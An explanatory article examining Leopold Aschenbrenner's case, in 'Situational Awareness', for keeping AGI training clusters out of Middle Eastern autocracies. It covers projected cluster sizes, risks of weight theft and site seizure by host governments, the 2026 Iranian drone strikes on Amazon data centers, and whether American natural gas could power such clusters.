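# Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument against building AGI clusters in the Middle East

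## What does the essay claim about where AGI clusters should be built?

*Situational Awareness* is a 165-page series of essays about the near future of artificial intelligence. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had been a researcher at OpenAI until that spring, published it online in June 2024. Most of the series is about how fast AI will improve and what the American government should do about it. A two-page section near the middle, "The Clusters of Democracy", argues that the computer clusters that will train and run the most powerful AI systems should be built in the United States or a close democratic ally. Aschenbrenner's main worry is the Middle East, where, he writes, autocratic governments were offering AI companies electricity and money to build clusters.

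Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the cognitive work of skilled people, including AI research. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human at that work. A cluster is a very large group of AI chips, in one or more data centers, that a company uses together to train or run a model. Training produces the model's weights, a file of numbers, and anyone who copies that file has the model. Inference is running the model after training, for customers or for research. People in the field measure clusters in H100-equivalents (one is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100 chip) and in gigawatts of electricity. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor.

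### The author and his fund

Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI in 2023, on its Superalignment team, which studied how people might control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. In a *Fortune* profile, Goldman (2025) reports that the company's official reason was that he had leaked internal information. Aschenbrenner says the "leak" was a brainstorming document on safety and security that he had shown to three outside researchers, and that he was really fired over an earlier memo, which called OpenAI's defenses against foreign theft of its model weights badly inadequate. OpenAI denies that his security complaints led to his departure. He was thus already worried about foreign states stealing weights before he wrote publicly about where clusters should be built.

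Aschenbrenner also has a financial stake in the buildout. Alongside the essay, he launched a hedge fund of the same name that bets on chip, data-center and power companies. Its past holdings include Vistra, the kind of American power company that stands to gain if the clusters are built in the United States. The fund lost about 67% in July 2026 and had to sell billions of dollars of its technology investments, according to NDTV's *He Was Called The "Nostradamus" Of AI, Then His Fund Lost Billions*. By November it had more than $10 billion, mostly in private companies, and talks were under way about borrowing to invest again, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*. One former OpenAI researcher told Goldman that many people who accept his arguments still disapprove of his stoking a US–China race or raising money on AGI hype.

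### How big the clusters would be

The passage on location closes a chapter about industrial scale, and it makes little sense without the numbers that come before it. Aschenbrenner projects the largest single training cluster in the world, starting from the one that OpenAI used for its GPT-4 model:

| Year | H100-equivalents | Cost | Power | Comparable to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 10,000 | about $500 million | about 10 megawatts | 10,000 average homes |
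| 2024 | about 100,000 | billions | about 100 megawatts | 100,000 homes |
| 2026 | about 1 million | tens of billions | about 1 GW | the Hoover Dam, or a large reactor |
| 2028 | about 10 million | hundreds of billions | about 10 GW | a small or medium US state |
| 2030 | about 100 million | over $1 trillion | about 100 GW | over 20% of US electricity production |

Everything below the first row is extrapolation. Training compute had been growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, or tenfold every two years, and Aschenbrenner assumes this rate will continue.

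For the first row, Aschenbrenner uses outside estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, and he counts each H100 as two to three A100s. He calculates the cluster's cost in two ways, and both give about $500 million. The first is to rent 25,000 A100s at a dollar an hour each for two to three years. The second is to buy 10,000 H100s at $25,000 each and double the total, since chips are only about half of a cluster's cost.

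Aschenbrenner assumes that each H100-equivalent needs one kilowatt of power, including cooling and networking. Chips in 2024 needed about 1.4 kilowatts in total, but he expects some gains in efficiency. A hundred million H100-equivalents running all year would use 876 terawatt-hours, compared with total American electricity production of about 4,250. Ten thousand GPT-4 clusters would cost $5 trillion at the original price, but he estimates about $1 trillion by assuming that the computing power a dollar buys increases by about 35% a year. He calls these estimates rough, and they are, though an error of a factor of two or three would only move a row of the table by a year or so.

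Aschenbrenner thinks AGI itself probably needs only a cluster of about $100 billion, or less, which puts it at or before the 2028 row. The trillion-dollar cluster is for training and running superintelligence, or for AGI if it turns out to be harder than he expects. Where to build a 2028 cluster was already a pressing question in 2024, because chips might take a year to get but power, land and permits take much longer. He reports that "Where do I find 10GW?" had become a favorite topic of conversation in San Francisco. One large uncertainty he flags is whether engineers will learn to spread a single training run over, say, a hundred sites. If they do, nobody has to find 10 GW in one place, and finding power gets a lot easier.

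### The argument in order

"The Clusters of Democracy" is an exhortation, and some of its support sits in other chapters. Put in order, the steps are these:

1. The clusters that companies are planning now may turn out to be the ones that train and run AGI and superintelligence. They may look like infrastructure for ordinary tech products, but on a forecast that makes AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", they could be much more than that.

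2. Superintelligence will give its first owners a decisive military advantage. Aschenbrenner's model is the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years defeated the world's fourth-largest army in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 dead, the Iraqis between 20,000 and 50,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could open a gap as wide as that, because the AI would get through decades of military research in a few years. If progress is fast enough, months might do.

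3. A government that controls the ground under a cluster can get at what is inside. It could steal the weights and perhaps pass them to China, it could seize the buildings and run AGI itself, or it could get its way merely because everyone knows it might.

4. Nobody can undo the loss. In the chapter itself this point gets a single adjective, "irreversible", but the reasons are elsewhere in the series. A rival with a copy of an AI that can do AI research could start its own run to superintelligence at once, and the American lead would be gone. A dictator who got there could also command robot soldiers and police who never mutiny, which would remove the usual ways in which dictatorships end.

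5. Companies should therefore build the clusters in America or in close democratic allies.

The first step is only that a given site "may" host AGI, but even a modest chance is reason enough to keep the site at home if the loss would be permanent and would decide the military balance. The argument therefore depends heavily on irreversibility. It also depends heavily on the move from AGI to superintelligence, because the military claims are about superintelligence. Aschenbrenner expects that move to be quick because he forecasts that AGI systems will automate AI research and squeeze a decade of algorithmic progress into about a year. A reader who doubts that forecast can still think it unwise to put sensitive technology under a foreign autocrat, but that is a more ordinary worry, which governments usually handle with contracts, inspections and export licenses.

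Aschenbrenner makes two historical comparisons. He asks whether Americans would want "some capricious Middle Eastern dictatorship" to control the infrastructure of the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the atomic bomb. He also recalls that in the 1970s the United States came to regret its dependence on Middle Eastern oil and worked hard to escape it. The oil comparison fits his warning that a host government could use its position as leverage, but it fits his claim that the danger would be permanent less well, since by his own account the United States did escape its dependence.

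Aschenbrenner argues several times that AGI clusters should be built in the United States. In the chapter on rivalry with China, he writes that America must build them at home and not in dictatorships "that offer easy money". In the chapter that predicts a government-run AGI project by 2027 or 2028, one of the project's tasks is to ensure that the trillions of dollars of cluster construction happen in the United States. On page 158, near the end, he includes the demand in a creed he calls "AGI realism", which holds that the core AGI infrastructure must be controlled by America, "not some dictator in the ...". Just before that, he criticizes the effective accelerationists, a loose movement that wants AI progress without restraint, for professing to defend American freedom while being unable to resist dictators' cash.

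Aschenbrenner's wording varies slightly. On page 87 he allows, in brackets, for clusters in close democratic allies, but in later passages he mentions only the United States or American control. He doesn't say in the chapter which allies are close enough. He comes nearest to a list in a later passage on a coalition to develop superintelligence, where he names Britain, because Google DeepMind is there; Japan and South Korea, for their role in the chip supply chain; and NATO's other core democracies, as an industrial base. He would probably accept a 10 GW cluster in Norway, for example, but these passages don't settle the question.

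### What prompted it in 2024

Aschenbrenner had heard that such projects were already under way. He mentions a rumor, linked to a Twitter post, that someone was building a 1 GW cluster of 1.4 million H100-equivalents in Kuwait, about the size his table gives for 2026. (By his own rule of thumb, that many chips would draw 1.4 GW.) He also writes that Middle Eastern autocracies had been offering "boundless power and giant clusters" in return for a seat at the AGI table. On page 87, where he warns that stolen weights might end up in China, he links to a *New York Times* report of November 27, 2023 about G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, and its ties to China. He does not name G42 in the passage or describe what the newspaper found.

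This is thin evidence that AGI clusters were about to leave the United States, and Aschenbrenner doesn't overstate it. He writes that some companies "are rumored" to be betting on the region, and a note at the front of the series lists San Francisco gossip among his sources. His argument can stand without the Kuwait rumor because it depends on companies having a reason to go abroad, and he supports that claim better.

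Electricity is the main reason to consider building in the Middle East. American generation had grown by barely 5% in ten years, there was little spare capacity, and long contracts tied up most of the existing supply. A new nuclear plant takes about a decade to build, so a government that can offer a site with power already connected is attractive to companies building clusters. Aschenbrenner blames the American shortage on permitting rules, utility regulation and corporate climate pledges, which he calls self-made barriers. He proposes burning American natural gas, or at least deregulating enough that other sources can grow quickly.

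### What he would let other countries have

Aschenbrenner worries much less about chip factories abroad than about data centers abroad, so he does not call for bringing the whole AI industry back to the United States. He compares making chips overseas to having uranium deposits there, and putting the AGI data center overseas to building and storing nuclear bombs there. He would welcome more American chip production as insurance against a crisis over Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the advanced chips. But American chip plants have been slow and expensive to build, and he guesses that the country should put data centers first and rely more on Japan and South Korea for factories.

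On pages 153–154, Aschenbrenner sketches two circles of cooperation. The inner one, for democracies, follows the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Churchill and Roosevelt secretly pooled their work on the atomic bomb and promised not to use it against each other. The outer one follows Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American program that shared civilian nuclear technology with other countries, and the later nonproliferation treaty and inspection agency. The United States and its partners would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with a broad group of countries, "including non-democracies", and promise not to use it offensively against them. In return, those countries would give up their own superintelligence projects, make safety commitments about the AI they deploy, and accept limits on uses that could also serve military purposes.

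Under a bargain like that, a Gulf monarchy could, as a customer or treaty partner, have the medicines, software and economic growth that superintelligence produced, while the weights and machines were kept in another country.

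## Could a host government steal, seize or exploit an AGI cluster?

Aschenbrenner covers theft, seizure and leverage in one sentence on page 87, with a footnote. He said much more to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024), an interview of about four and a half hours released with the essays. His main example throughout is the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and he asks, "Would you do the Manhattan Project in the UAE?"

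### Copying the weights

To steal a model, a thief has to get a copy of its weights out of the building. Spies can try this from anywhere by hacking the network or bribing an engineer, but Aschenbrenner notes in a footnote that side-channel attacks are much easier with physical access. These attacks recover a secret from the physical traces a computer leaves while it works. A chip's power use, timing and faint radio signals vary slightly with the operations it performs, and someone who records enough of this can sometimes calculate the encryption key in use. The weights of a large model may fill terabytes, which is far too much to extract this way, but a key is typically only 32 bytes. A thief who has the key and a copy of the encrypted disk can decrypt the weights.

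Encrypting the model's weights and keeping the keys at home protects them well in storage, but the chips have to decrypt them to run the model. Confidential computing, a set of hardware features, narrows this gap by keeping data encrypted until it is inside the processor, so that even the people who run the building can't read it. Aschenbrenner wants much better versions of it, but he warns that hardware encryption "regularly gets side-channeled" and can only be one layer of defense among several. In Texas, the other layers would be guards, cameras and vetted technicians, but these would offer less protection in Abu Dhabi because a government that wanted the weights could replace the guards.

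Aschenbrenner refers readers to a report on weight security by the American research institute RAND, which he calls the best public resource on what full protection would take. The measures he lists include data centers with no connection to outside networks, physical security like that of the most secure military bases, staff with security clearances, and close scrutiny of the whole hardware supply chain. He argues that inference clusters need the same protection, because companies will use them to run automated AI researchers and so will keep the most valuable weights there too. He also cites a scale from 0 to 4 that Google DeepMind published in 2024 and matched to RAND's five levels. Google rated itself at 0. As he reads the scale, a lab needs level 3 to hold off a country like North Korea, and level 4 to have any real chance against a top-priority effort by the most capable states.

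The scale sorts attackers largely by skill and money, so a Gulf state would probably not rank at the top. But it would have plenty of time near the machines, which better spy agencies struggle to get. It would also control the building's power supply and the staff's visas.

A copied model isn't much use without a large cluster to run it on. Aschenbrenner told Patel that China could build the cluster and would lack only the weights. He said the Gulf states have "weird ties to China" and could send it the weights. Patel doubted that stolen material would be so easy to use, because much of a lab's skill is in its researchers' heads and Chinese engineers would have to adapt the code to different chips. Aschenbrenner answered that weights are the finished product, so whoever steals them needs far less of that skill than somebody who steals research notes.

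Aschenbrenner argues convincingly that physical access makes theft easier, and that nobody should rely on encryption alone to stop a government that has such access. He offers much less evidence that a Gulf government would want to pass the weights on. He gives no case of a host government copying a model from a foreign company's data center, and a ruler caught doing so could lose access to American chips and perhaps American military protection. But copying can be secret, and a ruler who expected not to be caught might take the risk.

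### Seizing the site

Nobody can seize a data center secretly. Aschenbrenner described to Patel a scenario in which Middle Eastern dictatorships host a quarter of the computing capacity and seize it "when things get hot". The Americans would still have three times as much as the hosts, but he doesn't find that reassuring. Patel asked why the ratio should matter if the important thing is to have enough for, say, 100 million AI researchers. Aschenbrenner replied that a third of that is still 33 million extremely smart scientists, which might be enough to design terrible biological weapons.

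Is 3 to 1 a narrow lead? One way to judge is to turn it into time. On the essay's trend of half an order of magnitude (roughly threefold) a year, the lead in years is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio divided by 0.5:

| Share of computing power seized | Owner's remaining power to host's | Lead in years of growth |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 to 1 | about 2.6 |
| 10% | 9 to 1 | about 1.9 |
| 25% | 3 to 1 | about 1 |
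| 40% | 1.5 to 1 | about 0.35 |

This estimate is crude, since the trend describes the largest training runs and the shares are of all computing power, but it shows how much the danger depends on the share seized. If the host seized 25%, the American lead would be at the bottom of the one-to-three-year range that Aschenbrenner thinks could be decisive, while a seizure of 5% would leave it near the top. The lead would then widen if the United States stopped selling chips to the host and kept building at home. With American computing power tripling each year, a 3 to 1 advantage would become 9 to 1 within a year.

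The host would also need a model to run on the chips. Aschenbrenner estimates that American labs' algorithmic secrets, if they can keep them, could easily be worth 10 to 100 times more computing power in the race with China. If a Gulf host were as far behind, seizing a quarter of the chips would still leave it 30 to 300 times behind in effective computing power. Seizure would be much more dangerous if the host also stole the newest model weights, because the stolen AI could do the missing research and close most of that gap. A careful owner would therefore keep the decryption keys outside the country and have the machines erase their working copies of the weights if they lost contact with the owner. The host could get around this by copying the weights before seizing the cluster, or it could make do with a published model such as Meta's Llama.

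Aschenbrenner doesn't discuss how a host government would keep a seized cluster running. Chips, cables and cooling pumps break all the time in a cluster of millions of chips. Foreign engineers may leave, software updates would stop, and replacement chips would need an American export license. Saudi Arabia did keep the oil flowing when it took over Aramco from its American owners between 1973 and 1980, but it negotiated the takeover, paid for it and kept much of the staff. It could also buy drilling equipment from many countries, whereas only a handful of firms can make the most advanced AI chips. A seized cluster would probably decline over months or years. This seriously weakens Aschenbrenner's argument if the race to superintelligence takes a decade, but not if the decisive part takes about a year, as he expects.

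If companies do learn to spread a training run over many sites, a host with one site in a hundred could seize only about 1% of the chips, but the model's weights could become easier to steal. In the simplest way of spreading the work, every site holds a full copy of the model, trains it on different data and then exchanges updates with the others, so the weights could be stolen from any of the hundred sites. Engineers can instead give each site only a piece of the model, but this requires far more traffic between sites.

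### Leverage, and the argument about China

A host government could gain influence from a cluster without touching the machines. If an American company has its best cluster in the Emirates, the company and its government will hesitate to offend the Emirates. Aschenbrenner warns that this gives the host a seat at the AGI table, which a ruler might use to ask for the newest model, more chips or silence about a war. The threat is strong if a large share of the company's capacity is in one country and every other cluster is full, but weak if the company can move its work elsewhere in a week. The host also risks losing the American chips and software it needs to keep the site useful.

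Patel wondered whether it was too late, because Gulf rulers were already excited about AGI and wouldn't settle for only its peaceful uses. Aschenbrenner thought it wasn't, because the UAE had money but no leading lab, and American export controls already restricted its supply of Nvidia chips. He said this in 2024, before the Gulf chip agreements of 2025.

He gave more weight to the argument that Gulf states will turn to China if America refuses them, saying it had some merit. As in the essay, his answer was to share the benefits of AI. The UAE could use AI products, run Meta's recommendation engines or run last-generation models, so he doesn't object to every data center in the Gulf. But he told Patel that it is hard to tell inference computing from training computing. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and being scored on them, looks a lot like inference,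 and a company can later connect clusters that it built separately. He compared such sites to uranium refineries. A rule allowing only last-generation models would therefore be hard to enforce without a limit on the size of the site or an inspector who could check what was running there, and he proposes neither in the interview.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner*, accepts the worry about theft and seizure with hardly any argument. He agrees that a company could fool itself into believing that a site is only for inference, and he treats OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's interest in building in the UAE as evidence against him. His best point is that China might as well use its chips at home, since Beijing knows that a data center in the UAE isn't secure for China either and would have to fill it with Chinese chips. This weakens the claim that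 turning down the Gulf states would drive them to China, though Gulf money could still go into clusters in China.

Mowshowitz is more sympathetic to this part of the argument than to the rest. He disputes that cooperation with China is hopeless, and he sees little evidence that China would be the more reckless side. He also says he roughly accepts the AGI forecasts for the purposes of the post, so his agreement about the Gulf is not independent evidence for them.

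### Bombs, uranium and oil

Aschenbrenner's comparison of foreign chip factories to uranium deposits holds up fairly well. A government that captured a chip factory would get no AI model and would need many more steps to produce one, just as a country with uranium ore needs many more steps to produce a bomb. But a country can often buy ore from another supplier, while the most advanced chips have almost no suppliers outside Taiwan. Losing the Taiwanese factories would therefore hurt the United States badly, even if nobody stole anything.

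The United States has stored nuclear bombs in other countries for decades, including in Turkey, with American guards and coded locks, so keeping them abroad is less absurd than Aschenbrenner implies when he compares foreign AGI data centers to them. Americans could guard a compound for AI chips in the same way, but it would be harder to protect. Unlike a bomb in a vault, it would need gigawatts from the local grid, and thieves could copy its files without leaving anything missing for the guards to notice. The analogy also only works for a site that holds AGI, and an ordinary commercial data center in 2024 was nothing like a bomb. The uranium refinery from the interview is the better comparison, because a refinery can serve peaceful customers for years and then switch to another use.

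A host government's leverage over a cluster can be compared to the leverage Arab oil producers had in 1973, when they cut output and stopped selling to the United States. Prices roughly quadrupled, and Americans had no quick substitute. The owner of a cluster couldn't quickly replace it either if a Gulf government switched it off. But oil was the Gulf's own product, and the producers could sell it to other buyers. In the AI trade, the Gulf supplies land, power and money, and depends on the United States and its allies for chips. Each side could therefore hurt the other, which was much less true in 1973. The balance would shift toward the host as more finished clusters stood on its soil, because the United States can't withhold chips that have already been delivered.

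### The leaks at home

Aschenbrenner also describes American labs as so careless that they are practically giving their secrets to China. He tells of an engineer who stole AI code from Google, probably the most secure of the labs, by pasting it into Apple Notes and exporting it as a PDF. In his view, the most urgent things to protect in 2024 were algorithmic secrets. These were in the heads and on the laptops of people in San Francisco, so moving a cluster from Kuwait to Texas would not protect them.

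If China can already steal what it likes from California, the cluster's location makes little difference to the risk of Chinese theft, at least until the labs improve their security. Aschenbrenner quotes an unnamed security expert who thought that China could probably still get the weights after a private lab's crash security program, if it made this its top priority. The expert thought only something like a government project could bring the odds down to single digits. The case for building at home gets stronger as security there improves. Suppose China's chance of stealing the weights from a US site is 80%. A foreign site can then add at most 20 percentage points. But if a government project cuts the chance at home to 5%, a foreign site where it is still 50% becomes by far the weakest point in the system.

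An American site would be necessary for the kind of security Aschenbrenner wants, though far from sufficient. His program relies on a state's powers to vet employees, threaten leakers with prison and put armed guards around a building. The US government can use these powers fully in Texas, but in Abu Dhabi it needs the consent of the government it is worried about. A close ally could offer something similar under a treaty, which is presumably why he makes an exception for allies. An American site would also prevent seizure by a foreign host, even if the lab's computer security were poor.

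### Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centers

In 2026 Iran attacked data centers in the Gulf, a threat that the essay's passage on location doesn't mention. The United States and Israel had gone to war with Iran in late February. On March 1, drones hit Amazon's cloud facilities in the region and knocked out two of the three zones in its UAE operation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. The Uptime Institute, which studies data-center reliability, called it the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of this size. Amazon said that drones had "directly struck" two data centers in the UAE and that another drone had landed near one in Bahrain, according to the Associated Press report *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026). The blasts damaged the buildings and cut off power, and water from the fire suppression caused further damage.

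*Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports that the strikes disrupted banking, payments, ride sharing and food delivery. Another round of attacks disrupted the Bahrain service later in March, according to Arab News' *Amazon's cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks*. At the end of April, Amazon expected repairs to take several months. On September 15 it announced that it could not restart several sites in Bahrain and one in the UAE, according to Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (2026). Customers lost the data they had stored only at those sites. Haranas's *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility, citing Amazon's support for the American military.

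A third country carried out the strikes, and the UAE and Bahrain were victims along with Amazon. The strikes are therefore no evidence for Aschenbrenner's claim that Gulf rulers are untrustworthy hosts. They do support his conclusion that AGI clusters should not be built in the region, because a cluster in the Gulf is within reach of Iranian drones and an enemy of the United States may see an American company's building there as a target. Chan notes that the fences, guards and alarms that protect data centers against intruders do not stop missiles.

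After the damage, most of Amazon's customers resumed work in other regions using backups or data they could still reach, according to an Amazon statement quoted by Haranas. The owner of an AGI cluster could likewise keep copies of the weights in another country, though it would have to guard each copy. It could not keep a spare 10 GW of chips and power. Amazon spreads its work over many buildings so that losing one has little effect, and a single giant training site lacks that protection.

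Distance from Iran has nothing to do with democracy, however. Amazon also has a cloud region in Israel, a democracy within range of the same missiles. South Korea, one of the partners Aschenbrenner names for his coalition, borders North Korea. Taking the lesson of March 2026 seriously would mean judging every possible host by its enemies and the range of their drones, as well as by its government.

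## Can American natural gas power clusters of this size?

The United States can keep AGI clusters at home only if it can power them. Aschenbrenner covers this in about three pages, using estimates he worked out with help from the energy writer Austin Vernon. He thinks American gas could supply even the 100 GW cluster in the last row of his table.

### Why electricity runs short first

He expects the money to be available. Investment of $1 trillion a year in AI would be about 3% of American GDP, compared with 0.4% for the Manhattan and Apollo programs in their peak years. But private investors in Britain put a total of about 40% of GDP into railways over the 1840s.

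Aschenbrenner worries less about chips than about power. The world produced about 5 to 10 million H100-equivalents of AI chips in 2024, almost enough for the cluster he projects for 2028. Those chips used less than 10% of TSMC's most advanced production. Memory and advanced packaging, which connects chips to memory, were tighter limits in the short run, but he considers them comparatively easy to expand.

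Aschenbrenner explains in a footnote why power could run out while chip factories still have spare capacity. Smartphones took close to half of the most advanced chips, and a phone is idle most of the time, whereas an AI chip runs near full power day and night. If TSMC makes the same number of chips but sells more of them to data centers, electricity demand rises steeply. American utilities had just raised their forecast of five-year demand growth from 2.6% to 4.7%, which is far too little for a 100 GW cluster. He wonders when technology companies will start buying aluminum smelters for their power contracts.

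### The gas and the wells

His plan begins with the Marcellus and Utica shale, the gas fields around Pennsylvania, which were producing about 36 billion cubic feet a day. He calculates that this much gas could generate just under 150 GW with simple generators, or 250 GW with combined-cycle plants, which also use the exhaust heat. These figures imply that the plants turn about 33% and 55% of the gas's energy into electricity, which is reasonable. But customers already buy that gas, so a new cluster would depend on how much extra gas companies can drill for.

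Aschenbrenner estimates that a 100 GW cluster would need about 1,200 new wells, each producing 0.01 bcf/d. One rig drills about three wells a month, so 40 rigs could drill them all in ten months. Adding 40 rigs would double the number then working in the Marcellus, but about 80 had worked there as recently as 2019. After that, he says, two new wells a month would replace the production lost from the old ones.

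These numbers are inconsistent. The table below applies his conversion rates to the whole plan, and its other figures are not in the essay. The middle column uses a third rate, 0.13 kilowatt-hours per cubic foot, from another of his footnotes.

| For a 100 GW cluster | Simple generators | Footnote's rate | Combined cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| GW from each bcf/d | 4.2 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Gas needed (bcf/d) | 24 | 18.5 | 14.4 |
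| New wells needed | 2,400 | 1,850 | 1,440 |
| Months of drilling with 40 rigs | 20 | 15 | 12 |
| Replacement wells a month | 37 | 28 | 22 |
| GW that 1,200 wells could supply | 50 | 65 | 83 |

His 1,200 wells would produce only 12 bcf/d, too little for 100 GW even with the most efficient plants. His estimate of the drilling needed to maintain production is further off. If each well yields 20 bcf over its life, as he assumes, maintaining 12 bcf/d takes about 18 new wells a month, which requires six rigs rather than the one he allows. His two wells a month would be about right for a 10 GW cluster, so he may have dropped a zero. Shale wells also decline fastest when they are new, so drillers would need more than 18 wells a month in the first years.

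The errors barely weaken his case. A 10 GW cluster needs 1.4 to 2.4 bcf/d of gas, and the United States produces a little over 100, so he is right that it would take only a few percent of the supply. For 100 GW, the corrected plan needs at most ten more months of drilling and a dozen rigs to maintain production. The larger problem is that he expects total demand, including inference, to be several times that of the biggest cluster. At 300 GW, AI would need 43 to 72 bcf/d, around half of current US production or more.

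Aschenbrenner argues that American gas production has more than doubled in a decade and could do so again. Shale gas production did more than double, but total production grew by only a little over half because older fields declined. The Atlantic Council's *To win the AI race the US needs an all-of-the-above energy strategy* (2025) concludes that gas can meet only part of AI's needs, because investors often punish companies that expand production. It cites a forecast that production would rise by 1.9 billion cubic feet per day (bcf/d) in 2025, while new export terminals for liquefied gas would take 1.6 bcf/d. The remaining 0.3 bcf/d would power a cluster of 1 or 2 GW.

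Producers will drill more if buyers make multi-year commitments, and some buyers have. EQT, the largest producer in Appalachia, had signed agreements to supply 1.4 bcf/d by July 2025, according to S&P Global. That is enough for a 10 GW cluster with combined-cycle plants. The *Journal of Petroleum Technology*'s *How AI's Power Appetite Is Opening a New Market for Natural Gas* estimates that data centers will add up to 6 bcf/d of demand by 2030. At Aschenbrenner's conversion rates, 6 bcf/d would power 25 to 42 GW across the entire industry.

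### Turbines and the price of a plant

Aschenbrenner thought building enough turbines and generators would be "the harder part". He considered it feasible because a combined-cycle plant takes about two years to build and simple generators take less time. By 2026, buyers had to wait more than two years for the turbine alone.

Three companies dominate the gas turbine market. In July 2026, GE Vernova had orders for 116 GW and was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). Siemens Energy had orders for almost 70 GW and waits of three years or more (Penrod, 2026, *Siemens' gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*). Mitsubishi had orders for 35 GW of its large turbines and planned to double its manufacturing capacity (Penrod, 2026, *Mitsubishi's large-frame gas turbine backlog reaches 35 GW*). These orders,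 from customers all over the world, total about 220 GW, and a 100 GW cluster would add nearly half that amount. New factories will increase supply, but Siemens Energy thinks high demand could last through 2035 (Penrod, 2026, *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*).

Some developers avoid the queue by using piston engines and small turbines derived from jet engines. Global Energy Monitor, a nonprofit that tracks power plants, found that planned engine capacity for American data centers more than tripled in the first half of 2026, to 45 GW. The group's report, *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double* (Martos 2026), says engines and simple turbines make up nearly half of the gas capacity proposed for data centers. These engines and turbines arrive sooner but burn more gas for the same electricity, so a real buildout would probably fall near the middle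 column of the table above.

Plants have become much more expensive as well. Aschenbrenner took his figure of under $1,000 per kilowatt from a 2019 government cost database. Martos uses $1,375 for simple turbines and $2,000 for combined-cycle plants, and the investment bank Lazard notes that recent quotes for combined-cycle plants are higher than the costs in its own 2026 study. Two projects for data centers, both described below, give some idea of the range:

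| Basis | Cost per kilowatt | Cost of 100 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | under $1,000 | about $100 billion |
| Simple turbines, Martos | $1,375 | $138 billion |
| Plants for Meta in Louisiana | about $1,560 | $156 billion |
| Combined cycle, Martos | $2,000 | $200 billion |
| Portsmouth, Ohio | about $3,620 | $362 billion |

Even the highest of these prices wouldn't stop an AI company. A gigawatt of AI cloud computing can bring in $10 billion to $12 billion a year, according to SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies chips and data centers. At the Ohio price, a one-gigawatt gas plant costs about four months of that revenue. A one-year delay in getting power costs roughly three times as much as the plant, which explains why Elon Musk's xAI installed more than 500 megawatts of turbines near its data centers when the grid couldn't supply power quickly enough.

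### What companies are building

Several projects closely resemble the plan in the essay. At Homer City, Pennsylvania, developers are converting a former coal plant to burn Marcellus gas and supply up to 4.5 GW to a data center campus (*Fortune*, 2025). Meta's Hyperion data center in Louisiana is close to the Haynesville Shale, another large gas field. Meta is paying the local utility for gas plants there, and three related projects total 1.8 GW and $2.81 billion (Wiseman, *EIA Triples U.S. Projected Natural Gas-Fired Power Generation Growth Through 2030*, 2026). In November 2026, Ohio approved two gas plants that will serve only data centers (Zuckerman, *Ohio approves two large power plants exclusively for data centers*, 2026).

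The largest plan is for Portsmouth, a former uranium enrichment site in southern Ohio. SB Energy, part of the Japanese group SoftBank, intends to build a 10 GW data center there with 9.2 GW of gas generation. Japan is to provide $33.3 billion for the gas plants under a trade agreement, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026). Transmission lines are to cost another $4.2 billion. OpenAI joined in August, and construction is planned to take six years, according to Shillcock's *OpenAI joins data center venture at former nuclear enrichment site* (2026).

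Oil & Gas Watch's *Huge gas power plant and data center planned in southern Ohio* (2026) reports that Ohio regulators were still considering the first plant, of 1.7 GW, in late November. Bloomberg's *SoftBank Planning Giant Ohio AI Data Center Powered by Gas* (2026) dates the gas plants to the end of the decade. So Portsmouth matches the 10 GW cluster in size but would come at least two years after 2028.

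Aschenbrenner's projection of about 1 GW for 2026 was close. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimated in September that the largest operating site, xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, had 946 MW of IT power. That figure excludes cooling, which his includes, so by his measure this American site is probably slightly over 1 GW. But this is only one point in his projection, and the next requires ten times as much power in two years, when the wait for a turbine alone can be three years.

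The same gap appears in national figures. In June 2026 the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, listed 66 GW of new gas capacity planned through 2030, up from 23 GW a year earlier. An EIA spokesperson told Wiseman that the agency adds up the plans that plant owners report, though E&E News' *Trump and AI spark a natural gas boom* calls the total a forecast. The whole country has firm plans, for all purposes, for two-thirds of the gas capacity that one 100 GW cluster would need. The EIA expects electricity use to grow by 0.9% to 1.6% a year through 2050. At that pace, it would take at least eleven years to add the 20% that Aschenbrenner expected one cluster to need by 2030.

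Global Energy Monitor also counts announced projects, so its total is much larger. It found 378 GW of American gas capacity in development, including 189 GW for data centers. But only 52 GW was under construction, including 16.9 GW for data centers, and more than half of the data-center projects had not named a turbine or engine manufacturer. Historically, about 30% of proposed American gas plants have gone into operation, according to an Axios report quoted by Human Progress. At that rate, about 57 GW of the proposed data-center capacity would go into operation.

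The plan probably hasn't failed for clusters of 10 GW or less, which Aschenbrenner thinks are enough for AGI. Companies are building them in the United States and using American gas, though the largest of these are a few years late. For a 100 GW cluster in 2030, the turbines would have to be on order already, and the reported plans fall well short.

### The rules he wanted to change

To remove the barriers he blames for the power shortage, Aschenbrenner wants exemptions from the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study a project's effects before approving it. He also wants easier federal permits for transmission lines, authority to override utility regulation, and federal land and rights of way for the new construction. The federal government has made some of these changes, mostly where they help natural gas.

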